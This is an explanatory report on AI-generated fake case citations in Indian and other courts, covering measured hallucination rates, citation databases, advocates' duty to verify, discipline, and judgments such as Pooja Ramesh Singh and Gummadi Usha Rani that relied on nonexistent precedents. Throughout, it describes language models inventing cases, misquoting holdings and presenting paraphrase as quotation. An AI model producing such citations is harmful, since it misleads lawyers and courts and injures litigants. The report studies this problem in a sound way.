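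Searching the web doesn't prevent all fake citations. The search may find nothing useful, and the model may then rely on what it learned in training. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) includes an extract from a November 2026 Guardian report that a British crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case, which came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Some real judgments on the web also repeat fake citations, including the appellate tribunal's judgment in the Essel case.

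Other mistakes happen after the search has found the right judgment. The model may state the holding too broadly, put quotation marks around its own paraphrase, or present the losing party's argument as the court's view. That last error is easier to make with Indian judgments, because many have no headings separating the facts from the issues. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025), which proposes a search system for these judgments, notes this difficulty. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces a test built from recent appellate cases and describes the typical failure as a confident claim beside a citation that does not support it.

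In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well five models with search could find citation errors planted in extracts from American appeal briefs. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Some of the misses came from restricted access to the judgments or their page numbers.

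The model found 84.4% of the errors, but it also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. Under the standard formula, that means about three in five of its alarms were wrong. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty, and in an ordinary petition with fewer faults, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

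Courts have also linked filings with fabricated cases to AI tools sold to lawyers. Charlotin lists an April 2026 decision in California involving three fabricated cases and a LexisNexis tool, and another involving one fabricated case and CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The entries don't show whether the tool's search failed or the lawyer misused its answer.

### Measured error rates

The most quoted figures come from two Stanford University studies, both now out of date. In a 2024 paper, Dahl and colleagues asked general chatbots questions about American federal cases, such as what a case with a given reference had decided. The chatbots hallucinated at least 58% of the time, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers about holdings by hand and found only 42 free of hallucination. The chatbots ran on 2023 models and answered without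 searching.

Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial research tools that search legal databases, including some that their makers advertised as free of hallucinations. In the 2024 tests, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still gave that range in the present tense in 2026. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) wrongly describes the range as the share of responses with false citations, but Magesh and colleagues also counted wrong statements of law and real citations that did not support the answer.

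Liu and colleagues provide the best recent measurement of fake citations. They gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users, and collected more than 8,000 case citations. They looked up each citation in CourtListener, a free archive of American judgments, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as fake if the case did not exist or the reference belonged to another case.

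The early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% wrong. The best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, got only 1.23% wrong, but the rate then rose again, reaching 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The difference between the last two rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

These rates leave out misquotations and misstated holdings, so the full error rate was higher. But the researchers modelled their tasks on filings in which courts had already found fakes, and everyday drafting may be easier. They tested only one company's free models, and only on American law. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and no comparable rate for the models of late 2026 appears to be public.

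The newer models in the study put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases. Half of the real cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. A lesser-known case may suit the argument better, but it also appears rarely in training text and takes longer to check.

The measured rate of fake citations can also depend on the database used to check them. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* checked the same model output against two versions of a national registry of court decisions, built ten weeks apart. The measured rate was 15% to 21% with the first version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the second, and the ranking of the four systems changed. Many of the supposed fakes were therefore real decisions missing from the first version. Anyone who checked Indian citations against only one free website would also risk counting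 real decisions as fake.

### Tests on Indian law

Researchers have tested models on Indian law, but apparently nobody has published a fake-citation rate, comparable to the Princeton figures, for Indian cases or for questions in an Indian language.

The closest test is in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025). The researchers asked chatbots and a human to find at least five suitable Indian cases, and assessors praised the human's answer for its "complete citations". The paper suggests that the models were trained mainly on Western legal texts and on few Indian judgments. The theory of one-off facts also supports this explanation. But it remains a guess, because India's courts and Indian Kanoon put a great many judgments online for free, and AI companies don't publish a full list of their training data.

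*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested language models on Indian legal exams, including the one for advocates-on-record. A good mark shows knowledge of law and procedure, but a model could earn one and still get page numbers in citations wrong.

In 2018, Parliament amended the Specific Relief Act, which governs court orders to perform a contract. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tests whether leading models remain confident in older precedents that the amendment displaced. Searching for a case name would not reveal this error. The researchers also study whether Indian law students who have come across fake citations check their sources more often.

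### How many cases are known

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. It contained 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), 712 in December 2025 (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

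Charlotin relies on tips from readers, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He generally leaves out mere allegations, but makes some exceptions, which he describes as a matter of judgment. One exception was the Essel case, which he listed in May 2026, two months before the Supreme Court made its findings.

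An entry doesn't have to involve a lawyer or a punishment. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Most of the entries involving lawyers didn't identify the AI tool.

No Indian total seems to be public. In June 2026, the database had 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada and 74 from Australia, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report. India ranked lower, so it had at most 74. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a July 2026 article by the news site MediaNama that lists ten Indian cases. The Indian record is also very new. Willison's list of countries in May 2025 did not include India, and a Bar and Bench columnist writing about the American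 cases wrote that no Indian incident had yet made headlines.

The true number must be higher, especially in India. A fake enters the count only if someone notices it, a court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. The Essel order came out in 2024, and Aggarwal and colleagues point out that neither side's lawyers nor the appellate tribunal noticed its fakes. Only the second appeal exposed them. If the company's director had given up after losing the first appeal, the order would still look sound. "Mercy vs Mankind", Justice Nagarathna's example in February, may not be in the count, since nobody has linked it to a written decision.

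Charlotin says his coverage of American cases is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. Coverage also depends on local effort. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October, including suspected ones.

Errors in the database are a smaller concern. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, reviewed 117 American entries involving lawyers and their staff and found one duplicate and two entries that listed the wrong kind of party.

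### Why cases can rise while error rates fall

The number of known cases depends on how many people use AI, how often it errs and how many of the errors somebody catches. Suppose that in one year lawyers draft 10,000 petitions with AI, 10% contain a fake citation and courts catch a tenth of those. That makes 100 known cases. If lawyers draft 40,000 the next year, 5% contain a fake and courts catch a fifth of those, there are 400 known cases, even though the error rate has halved.

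AI use has grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at American firms over the summer used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting fake citations, now that they know what to look for.

The quarterly count began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, but recent decisions take time to reach Charlotin, so the fall is probably less steep than it looks. Robert largely credits better models and tools. That is plausible, though it seems to conflict with the Princeton finding that rates rose between mid-2024 and late 2025. Both could be right if models improved during 2026 or if more lawyers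 moved to tools that search.

The errors may also be getting harder to detect. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes an American appeals court, which said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law. If models invent fewer cases but still misstate real ones, courts will catch a smaller share of the errors, so the number of recorded errors will fall faster than the actual number.

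Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases of hallucination, all things considered. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, puts the figure at one documented hallucination per 41,000 American court cases since 2023. But most of those court cases may have involved no AI, and the figure leaves out every fake that nobody caught. An advocate about to file an AI draft needs to know the chance that the draft contains a fake citation, which this figure doesn't measure.

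### The risk in one petition

If 2% of a model's citations are fake, each one has a 98% chance of being real. The chance that all 20 citations in a petition are real is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one fake. The table repeats the calculation with two rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

| Share of citations that are fake | 10 citations | 20 citations | 50 citations |
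|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o release) | 12% | 22% | 46% |
| 2% (the example above) | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 74% | 97% |

The calculation assumes that fakes occur independently of each other, which is unlikely. A model that lacks material on a subject will probably invent several authorities on it, while a petition about famous constitutional cases may contain no fakes. If fakes were independent and made up 2% of citations, only about one in half a million documents with 20 citations would contain six or more. The Essel order had six. Because fakes cluster, fewer petitions would contain any than the table suggests, but those that do would tend to contain several.

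Checking citations before filing greatly reduces the risk. If an advocate caught nine out of ten fakes, the share of fake citations would drop from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one fake in the 20-citation petition would fall from 33% to about 4%.

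## The advocate's duty to verify and the charge of misconduct

Indian advocates may use AI to prepare a case, but they commit misconduct if they cite AI-generated precedents without verifying them. Justices Narasimha and Aradhe of the Supreme Court of India set out this rule on 2 July 2026, in paragraph 7 of *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. They declared "zero tolerance" for breaches and added that the judgment has no bearing on "the rightful use of AI".

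The Bar Council of India (BCI) had taken much the same position a month earlier, in answering a question from Parliament. Choudhury reported on 4 June 2026, in *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?*, that the Council accepts AI for preliminary research, drafting help, summaries, indexing and transcription, but requires advocates to check every statute, precedent, quotation and proposition of law that AI supplies against an authoritative source. The Council also warned them not to upload privileged communications or confidential instructions to insecure platforms. An advocate who pastes a whole petition into a chatbot to check its citations could easily breach this confidentiality warning.

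The July rule on advocates' misconduct in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* is arguably *obiter*, because the judges could have set aside the tribunal's order without mentioning advocates. Nobody accused an advocate of citing the fake cases, and the bank swore that the tribunal had found them itself. A High Court would still be unlikely to ignore the rule, since the judges wrote that they were clarifying the law. In September, Justices Dipankar Datta and Sheel Nagu quoted the whole paragraph containing it as precedent in the Supreme Court's *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026), but the fake citations in that case were in a customs officer's penalty order. The Supreme Court does not seem to have applied the rule to an advocate yet.

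### Discipline, costs and contempt

The Advocates Act, 1961 punishes "professional or other misconduct" but does not define it. The BCI's standards of conduct give some guidance on what the phrase means. *Phantom Precedents: The Rise Of AI-Generated Case Law In Indian Courts*, a LiveLaw article, points to the standard that forbids advocates from influencing a court by illegal or improper means. That standard plainly covers knowingly citing a fake case, but it less clearly covers failing to check whether a case is real.

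Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *AI-Hallucinated Citations in Indian Courts* explains that, under section 35 of the Act, a State Bar Council that has reason to believe an advocate is guilty of misconduct must refer the case to its disciplinary committee. The council can act on a complaint or on its own initiative. The three-member committee hears the advocate and can summon witnesses and documents as a civil court does. If it suspends the advocate, it sets the length of the suspension, during which the advocate cannot practise in any Indian court.

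If the state committee doesn't decide a case within a year, the case passes to the Bar Council of India (BCI). The BCI can also take over a case under section 36, and the final appeal is to the Supreme Court under section 38.

According to LiveLaw's *Complete Supreme Court Quarterly Digest 2026*, the BCI's committee found an advocate guilty and imposed a penalty of ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) in *Monty Goyal v. Navrang Singh*, a 2026 case unrelated to AI. The Supreme Court set the decision aside because the committee had failed to consider the complainant's sworn statement that the complaint arose from a misunderstanding. A case about a fake citation should depend less on the complainant's goodwill, since anyone can look up the reference. But someone still has to file a complaint, and a client whose lawyer cited a fake case may never find out.

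Judges can't strike an advocate off the roll themselves. In *Supreme Court Bar Association v. Union of India* (1998), the Supreme Court held that its power to punish contempt does not include suspending an advocate's licence, because Parliament gave that decision to the bar councils. But the Court controls its own register of advocates-on-record (AoRs), and its rules allow it to remove an AoR for misconduct.

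| Measure | Who imposes it | Who can face it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | The court hearing the case | Usually a party, sometimes a lawyer | Payment to the other side or to a fund |
| Contempt of court | The Supreme Court or a High Court | Anyone | Up to six months in prison, a fine of up to ₹2,000, or both, under the Contempt of Courts Act, 1971 |
| Professional discipline | A bar council's disciplinary committee | Advocates only | Reprimand, suspension or removal from the roll |
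| Removal from the AoR register | The Supreme Court | AoRs only | Loss of the right to file cases there, permanently or for a period |

Costs are the quickest of these measures to impose, since the judge who finds the fake can order them in the same judgment. Contempt is much harder to establish. LiveLaw's *Phantom Precedents* argues that a fabricated precedent can amount to criminal contempt, depending on whether the advocate knew it was fake or was reckless, and on how much it affected the case. One fake citation could in principle lead to all four measures.

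### Why blame the advocate and not the program?

The BCI told Parliament that the machine "neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court." A chatbot is not enrolled as an advocate, has no right to appear in court and holds no licence that could be taken away.

The advocate signs the petition and owes the court a duty not to mislead it. The court relies on advocates to cite real judgments, and they can check each one before filing. An advocate who files a fake citation without checking it is therefore at fault, whatever tool produced it.

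Indian courts do rely on lawyers to cite real precedents. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh* the judges wrote that courts "implicitly trust lawyers" who cite precedents, and asked readers to imagine the hardship of verifying every one. Neeraj Kishan Kaul, the senior advocate who complained about the fakes in *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara*, said that a bench with 70 to 80 cases to hear would find it difficult to detect a falsehood (caalley, *Fake cases, twisted verdicts as petitioner files 'AI reply'*, 2025, reposted from the Times of India). If 75 cases cited ten authorities each, and a clerk needed six minutes to look up each authority and find the quoted passage, checking them all would take 75 hours.

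The court's trust in advocates' citations is already weakening, since court staff now check some of them before a case proceeds. That trust makes a fake citation more dangerous, but the advocate's duty to verify comes from signing the petition and would remain even if a clerk checked every citation afterwards.

The signature and the ability to check are harder to take for granted, because somebody else may have written the draft, the person signing may not be a lawyer, or the judgment may be hard to obtain.

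### When a junior writes the draft

The Madhya Pradesh High Court dealt with an office draft in *Piyush Mani Tiwari v. State of Madhya Pradesh*, a police officer's challenge to his dismissal. The State's written reply relied heavily on *State of Andhra Pradesh v. S.S. Mohammad Nisar*, "(2008) 5 SCC 230", to argue that a High Court may not reassess the evidence in such a case. Justice Vivek Kumar Singh caught the error by looking up the citation. He found no judgment of that name, and the reference belonged to *Sidhartha Vashisht v. State*, a criminal appeal about suspending a sentence.

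Bar & Bench's *Madhya Pradesh High Court slams State for citing fictitious case law*, published on 19 November 2026, quotes Singh as writing that the State had skipped "the basic professional duty of cross-checking". He sent the judgment to the State's Law Secretary and to the Advocate General, its chief lawyer. He expected the Advocate General's office to ensure that the drafting counsel verify every citation before anyone swears to the document. Bar & Bench reports no costs and no referral of a named lawyer for discipline.

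Singh thus made the drafter responsible for checking citations and the office responsible for ensuring that this is done. Paragraph 7 of *Pooja Ramesh Singh* is less precise, because it condemns an advocate who "cites" a fake case without specifying which advocate that is. A junior may write the citation, an AoR may file it and a senior advocate may read it out in court. All three are advocates, and each could say that checking was someone else's job.

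Responsibility is best placed on the advocate who signs the petition, since the signature identifies one person who had the last chance to stop the filing. The signer need not open all twenty judgments personally, because paragraph 7 requires verification but doesn't require the signer to do it alone. An advocate who asked a competent junior for a record of the checks and received a false one is much less to blame than one who never asked, and a disciplinary committee should be able to distinguish between them.

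### When the client supplies the cases

An advocate usually has to take a client's word on facts, and may have no way to check, for example, whether the bank telephoned on a Monday. But the advocate can find a judgment as easily as the client can, and is trained to read it. An advocate who files a fake precedent supplied by a client therefore has a much weaker excuse than one who repeats a client's false account of the facts.

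The Law Reporters' *India SC to Probe claim of AI-created Citations in Major Insolvency Dispute* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the bench in *Deepak Raheja* warned the hotel promoter that he would face consequences if the suspect cases in his rejoinder proved to be AI hallucinations. The next month his senior counsel, C.A. Sundaram, told the judges he had "never been more embarrassed". He read out an affidavit in which the AoR apologised unconditionally and promised to be more careful, and he asked to withdraw the rejoinder. The judges replied that they could not simply ignore the matter, and asked why the AoR should take the blame when, according to the rejoinder, the litigant had guided its drafting.

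The bench took a harsher view of the AoR in its judgment of 15 October 2026. According to Thyagarajan, Justices Datta and Augustine George Masih wrote that when they asked about the compilation of judgments, the AoR had tried to put the whole responsibility on the clients. This is hard to reconcile with the unconditional apology of December. The rejoinder and the compilation may be separate documents, or the judges may have come to see the statement about the client's guidance as an attempt to shift blame.

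The bench heard the appeals on their merits, despite Omkara's objection, and dismissed them. It had first proposed exemplary costs, a sum meant to deter others, but dropped them after learning that Raheja had died. The clients would have had to pay those costs, even though the judges had criticised their lawyer for blaming them.

Thyagarajan reports no finding of misconduct and no referral to a bar council, although Datta had quoted the July rule in another case six weeks earlier. The lawyers filed the disputed material months before the rule existed, which may partly explain the restraint. But the duty not to mislead a court is much older, and the judges could have asked a bar council to investigate on that basis.

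### When the litigant has no lawyer

*Heart and Soul Entertainment* began as a dispute between two film producers over a flat in Mumbai. Mohammed Yasin, who argued the company's side himself, gave the Bombay High Court written submissions in February and April 2025. Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Pulls Litigant For 'Dumping' On It Unverified, AI-Generated Submissions* that Justice Milind Sathaye and his clerks searched for one of the cases cited, *Jyoti w/o Dinesh Tulsiani v. Elegant Associates*, but could not find it. Yasin had supplied neither a reference nor a copy.

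Sathaye suspected that the submissions had been prepared with ChatGPT or a similar tool. Besides the missing case, he noted their green tick-boxes, bullet marks and repetition. These features do suggest a chatbot, but a person could also have produced them, so the missing case is better evidence. On 7 January 2026 he ordered Yasin to vacate the flat and to pay ₹50,000 to the High Court Employees Medical Fund within two weeks. He welcomed the use of AI for research, so long as the user verifies the results. He also warned that an advocate who filed such material might be referred to the Bar Council, a stricter measure.

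The company then went to the Supreme Court. On 20 March 2026, in *Heart and Soul Entertainment Ltd. v. Deepak s/o Shivkumar Bahry*, Justices Rajesh Bindal and Vijay Bishnoi removed the High Court's remarks about the missing case without deciding whether the company's director had cited it. They still called such citations a "menace" that is rampant in courts in India and throughout the world. Their order does not mention the ₹50,000, so Yasin presumably still owed it.

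The argument for blaming the advocate applies only in part to someone like Yasin. He signed his submissions, but he is not an enrolled advocate, so he has no professional duty for a bar council to enforce. He may not have known that chatbots invent cases, or where to check whether a case exists. Costs are a reasonable response because they address the wasted time without treating him as a failed professional.

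Oddly, the only person a court made pay in these cases was a litigant with no legal training. The lawyers for the hotel promoter and for the State of Madhya Pradesh were criticised. Other High Courts have also relied on rebukes. Bhatt & Joshi Associates mention that the Punjab and Haryana High Court rebuked lawyers for using AI in the middle of a hearing, which is a different fault from citing a fake case. A judge's rebuke is not the formal reprimand in section 35, which only a disciplinary committee can give.

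### Slips, and advocates without a paid database

An advocate who opens a judgment at page 617 and mistypes the page as "6/7" has verified the authority. Paragraph 7 does not apply to that advocate, whose fault is careless proofreading. It is unclear whether an advocate has done enough by confirming a case's name and number but missing an invented passage, because the judges did not define verification. Under the BCI's answer to Parliament, that check would not be enough, because the Council included quotations and propositions of law among the things an advocate must check.

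The ruling's wording also covers only "AI-generated precedents", which leaves out fakes from other sources. An advocate may copy an invented case from a website without knowing who or what wrote it. If the advocate's fault lies in failing to check, the source should make no difference. A disciplinary committee that followed the wording strictly would first need proof that AI produced the fake, which courts have rarely had. The BCI's version is better on this point because it covers any false case or fake quotation that an advocate files.

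An advocate's ability to check citations depends partly on money. Supreme Court judgments are free online, so an advocate without a legal database subscription can still verify most of the precedents that bind every court. But older High Court rulings may be impossible to find in free sources, and checking with them can take twice as long. An advocate on a small fee will not be paid for the extra hours.

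This makes the duty unequal but not unfair, because an advocate who cannot find a judgment can leave it out. Nobody has to cite 20 authorities, and Justice Bagchi complained in February that petitions already quote too many. The client still loses something when the missing authority is genuine and would have helped. The advocate could then tell the judge that the case appears in a secondary source but that they could not find a copy. The judge could decide what to do with it, and nobody would have been misled.

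In a speech in Marathi on 21 November 2026, Justice P.B. Varale of the Supreme Court told more than 3,000 advocates in Mumbai, "Never rely blindly on chatbots, never submit misleading AI-generated filings." Joshi, in *Never rely blindly on chatbots or submit misleading AI-generated filings*, reports that he also praised the courts' own translation tools but spoke of a digital divide facing lawyers in the talukas, the subdivisions of a district. The speech is not binding, but one of the event's organisers was the Bar Council of Maharashtra and Goa, which would hear complaints against many of those present.

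The divide matters because most cases end in the lower courts. Law and Other Things says that district courts finally decide over 85% of litigation, and argues that those courts have no means of noticing fake citations. Fake citations are therefore most likely to go unnoticed where advocates have the fewest resources to check them.

### Does intent matter?

Paragraph 7 does not mention knowledge or dishonesty, or distinguish between one invented passage and a hundred invented cases. On a literal reading, an advocate who believed a fake authority was real commits misconduct just as a forger does, because neither verified it.

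Earlier Supreme Court judgments support the opposite view. In the 1980s, the Court held in *Pandurang Dattatraya Khandekar v. Bar Council of Maharashtra* that negligence without moral delinquency is not professional misconduct. Two decades earlier, in *In re 'P', an Advocate*, it had treated simple negligence as insufficient but accepted that gross negligence could involve moral delinquency. Advocates charged with misconduct will rely on these cases, which the judges in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* did not cite.

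The two lines of authority are probably compatible. Indian lawyers know so well that chatbots invent cases that filing their output unread looks more like recklessness than an oversight, and *In re 'P'* leaves room to punish recklessness. Khandekar's case also differs because it concerned bad advice, whereas a fake precedent misleads a judge and injures the other side. But an advocate who checked 19 authorities and missed one has a good argument that this was ordinary negligence, and the July judgment does not really address that argument.

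The judges seem to have known that intent can affect the sanction. In a footnote they described an English case in which a junior at a large law firm accepted a fabricated quotation from a statute and the partners missed it. The English judge decided against contempt proceedings because there was no deliberate dishonesty, and they did not criticise that decision. The most sensible reading is that failing to verify is enough for misconduct, while intent and the number of fakes determine the penalty. Section 35 allows for this, since its penalties range from a reprimand to removal from the roll.

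An advocate's conduct after discovering a fake citation should also count. *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that at a hearing in *Gummadi Usha Rani* on 5 May 2026, Justices Narasimha and Aradhe remarked that parties cannot just rely on AI-generated material and apologise later. That is fair to a lawyer who apologises only when caught. But applying it to one who finds the mistake first and tells the court would punish the behaviour that limits the harm, and give other advocates a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes.

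### The Bar Council after the July ruling

The Supreme Court first turned to the BCI at the same hearing in May, when the judges asked it to set up a committee, including technical experts, to study AI in court proceedings and submit a report. They said they were not passing a formal order and did not want to prevent the use of AI.

The BCI's answer to Parliament, which Choudhury reported a month later, suggests that it saw little need for new rules. It cited the February hearing before Chief Justice Kant, so it was at least aware of his oral remarks. But it said that sections 35 and 36 of the Advocates Act could already deal with fake citations, and that it could issue guidance whenever required. Law and Other Things disagrees, arguing that the drafters of the conduct rules never anticipated invented cases. The BCI is right that its committees have the power to punish, but they lack a common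 standard of verification and any indication of which penalty fits which failure.

In the July judgment, Narasimha and Aradhe replaced the request with a direction, writing that "mere declaration of prohibitory action is not sufficient". They ordered the BCI to form a committee on advocates who submit fake precedents, prescribe a guiding principle for preventing such submissions, and specify the disciplinary action for violations. They set no deadline, and because they disposed of the appeal, there will be no further hearing in that case at which the BCI would have to report.

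A few days later the BCI announced committees, but not the one that *Pooja Ramesh Singh* required. webindia123's *BCI to set up committees next week* (2026) traces them to *Ajay Vijh v. Indian Banks Association*, a separate Supreme Court judgment on the legal profession. In that case, the Court ordered a performance audit of the disciplinary machinery of the BCI and the state councils, according to Mittal's *Supreme Court Directs Bar Council Of India To Audit Disciplinary System* (2026). LiveLaw's *Following Supreme Court Verdict, BCI To Audit State Bar Councils' Disciplinary Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the BCI planned to meet the following week and appoint expert committees to carry out the Court's directions. The audit could help, because a rule on fake citations depends on the disciplinary committees that enforce it.

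That same month, the BCI issued a circular on how lawyers, law students and interns may use social media. Bar & Bench's *BCI lays down regulations on social media ethics for lawyers* reports that new advocates must undertake to follow it before they enrol, and that state councils must teach existing advocates about the standards. The BCI could use the same method for a short rule on checking citations. By early December 2026, five months after the direction, there was no public sign that it had formed the AI committee or published any norms on fake citations, though it may have started work privately.

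There is also no public report of a bar council disciplining an advocate for an AI-generated fake citation. Disciplinary cases attract less publicity than court judgments, so an early reprimand could have gone unnoticed. The procedure is slow, too. If someone had complained the day after the July ruling, the state committee would have until July 2027 to decide the case before it passed to the BCI.

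## Judgments that rest on cases that do not exist

A judge can still catch a fake citation in an advocate's filing. If the judge relies on it, or introduces one, the fake citation supports an order that people must obey and that usually takes an appeal to undo. Justices Narasimha and Aradhe of the Supreme Court dealt with two such orders in 2026, one from a trial court in Andhra Pradesh and one from the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) in Mumbai.

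### A commissioner's report in Andhra Pradesh

*Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), a Supreme Court of India case, began as a suit over land. Rao's side asked for an injunction against Usha Rani's side, meaning a court order forbidding them to do something. The trial court sent an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports on its physical features. Usha Rani's side objected to the report. *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Amount to Misconduct, Not Mere Error* (Kanoi, 2026) reports that they said the commissioner had ignored earlier directions from the High Court, had not used the official surveyor and had colluded with Rao's side.

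The trial judge, whom MyJoyOnline identifies as a junior civil judge, rejected the objections on 19 August 2025. She gave the conventional reasons that a commissioner's report is one piece of evidence among others and that a party who alleges collusion must prove it with evidence and cross-examination. She then cited four nonexistent authorities, which LiveLaw describes as purported Supreme Court decisions.

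The defendants went to the Andhra Pradesh High Court, mainly because of the fake citations, and on 26 September the court asked the judge for a report. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time, had included its citations in good faith, and had since found that the judgments did not exist. She promised to check authoritative sources in future. Her admission establishes that the fakes came from her use of AI, which the Supreme Court's order leaves unclear. It contradicts Shrivastava, who reported that a litigant had cited them.

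On 21 January 2026 the High Court upheld her order. According to LiveLaw's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Citations Doesn't Vitiate Order If Correct Law Applied*, the court held that nonexistent citations do not invalidate an order if the judge considered the correct law and applied it properly to the facts. Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound* adds that the High Court regarded the law on commissioners' reports as settled. The defendants could still challenge the report at trial, so the ruling had done them little harm.

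The High Court took the matter seriously but accepted the judge's explanation and left her order in place. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents* quotes the passage in which the court told trial courts to prefer "actual intelligence over artificial intelligence" and warned that AI tools may fabricate authorities or cite irrelevant ones.

### "Not an error in the decision making"

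Narasimha and Aradhe took a much harsher view on 27 February. They wrote that relying on such judgments "would be a misconduct", not an error, and that legal consequences would follow. Misconduct can end a judge's career, whereas an appeal court corrects an error and the judge carries on.

LiveLaw and SCC Online both reported that such a decision "may" amount to misconduct, which is softer than the order's own wording. However, the two judges issued the order at the first hearing and said they still had to examine the issue in detail. The order records lawyers only for the defendants at that hearing. In the meantime, the judges barred the trial court from proceeding on the commissioner's report. They also appointed the senior advocate Shyam Divan as *amicus curiae*, a lawyer who assists the court without representing either side.

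At the hearing on 5 May, the judges asked who would be responsible if fake citations came from a judge's own research, Yadav reports in *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment*. Attorney General R. Venkataramani wanted to consult the information technology ministry first. Divan thought a white paper on AI by the Supreme Court's Centre for Research and Planning could be a starting point.

The judges also blamed India's lack of "sovereign" language models, and said that relying on open-source algorithms made hallucinations "invariable". This is doubtful, because an Indian model trained on text in the usual way would also produce unreliable page numbers. The judges also suggested a national database of judgments, which would help more, as long as the AI tool searched it before answering.

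The court was due to hear the case again on 26 May. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a later hearing or final decision. If the February direction still stands, the trial court has been unable to use the commissioner's report for nine months.

### The Essel guarantee

The dispute in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026) arose from a December 2013 agreement by Jammu and Kashmir Bank to lend Pan India Utilities up to ₹200 crore (₹2 billion). Essel Infraprojects, a company in the same group, guaranteed repayment and mortgaged 196 acres of land at Gorai in Mumbai. Insolvency Tracker's *NCLT go-ahead to insolvency process against Subhash Chandra firm Essel Infraprojects* describes Essel as one of the businessman Subhash Chandra's many companies facing insolvency.

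In 2014, the Bombay High Court approved two reorganisations that moved the land to another group company, Pan India Infraprojects. The bank renewed the loan in 2017 in a letter in which it asked the new owner for a mortgage and a guarantee but did not mention Essel's guarantee. Pan India Utilities then failed to repay. When the bank pursued Essel for ₹87.43 crore, Essel argued that its guarantee had moved with the land or that the 2017 letter had replaced it.

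On 28 August 2024, NCLT members Reeta Kohli and Madhu Sinha rejected these arguments and opened insolvency proceedings against Essel. Pooja Ramesh Singh, one of its suspended directors, appealed. The appellate tribunal (NCLAT) dismissed her appeal on 11 September 2025. It repeated the six authorities without noticing they were fake, but it also gave a good reason of its own, which was that under clause 8 of the guarantee, a merger involving Essel would not end Essel's liability. In the 2024 order, Sinha had quoted other parts of the guarantee but not that clause.

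Eleven days later, Singh obtained an interim order from the Supreme Court of India requiring both sides to keep matters as they were (*Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd & Anr*, 2025).

When Singh's counsel raised the fake citations, the bank swore that the tribunal had found them, not the bank's own lawyers. Justices Narasimha and Aradhe then asked, "What about the Appellate Tribunal?" On 2 July 2026, they set aside both orders without deciding whether Essel was liable, and told the NCLT to decide the matter again, preferably within two weeks.

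The NCLT took 53 days to decide again. On 24 August, two different members, Vinay Goel and Charanjeet Singh Gulati, reopened insolvency proceedings against Essel for the same amount and with the same insolvency professional in charge. They recorded in the new order that the Supreme Court had set aside the earlier orders, but did not mention AI or the fake citations. The table compares the support for each answer in the two orders.

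| Essel's objection | Support in the 2024 order, apart from the fake | Support in the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 letter left out the guarantee | The letter kept all existing terms | The same point, with clauses making the guarantee last until full repayment |
| The bank asked the land's new owner for a guarantee | The bank wanted to keep equivalent security | Clause 9, which makes the guarantee additional to other security |
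| The reorganisations moved the liability elsewhere | Extracts from the guarantee, without clause 8 | Clause 8 and the wording of the reorganisation scheme |
| The petition gave no date of default | The date on which the bank called in the guarantee | The same date, because Essel had to pay on demand |
| The bank was already pursuing other companies | A general statement of a secured creditor's rights | The settled rule that a creditor may pursue borrower and guarantors together |
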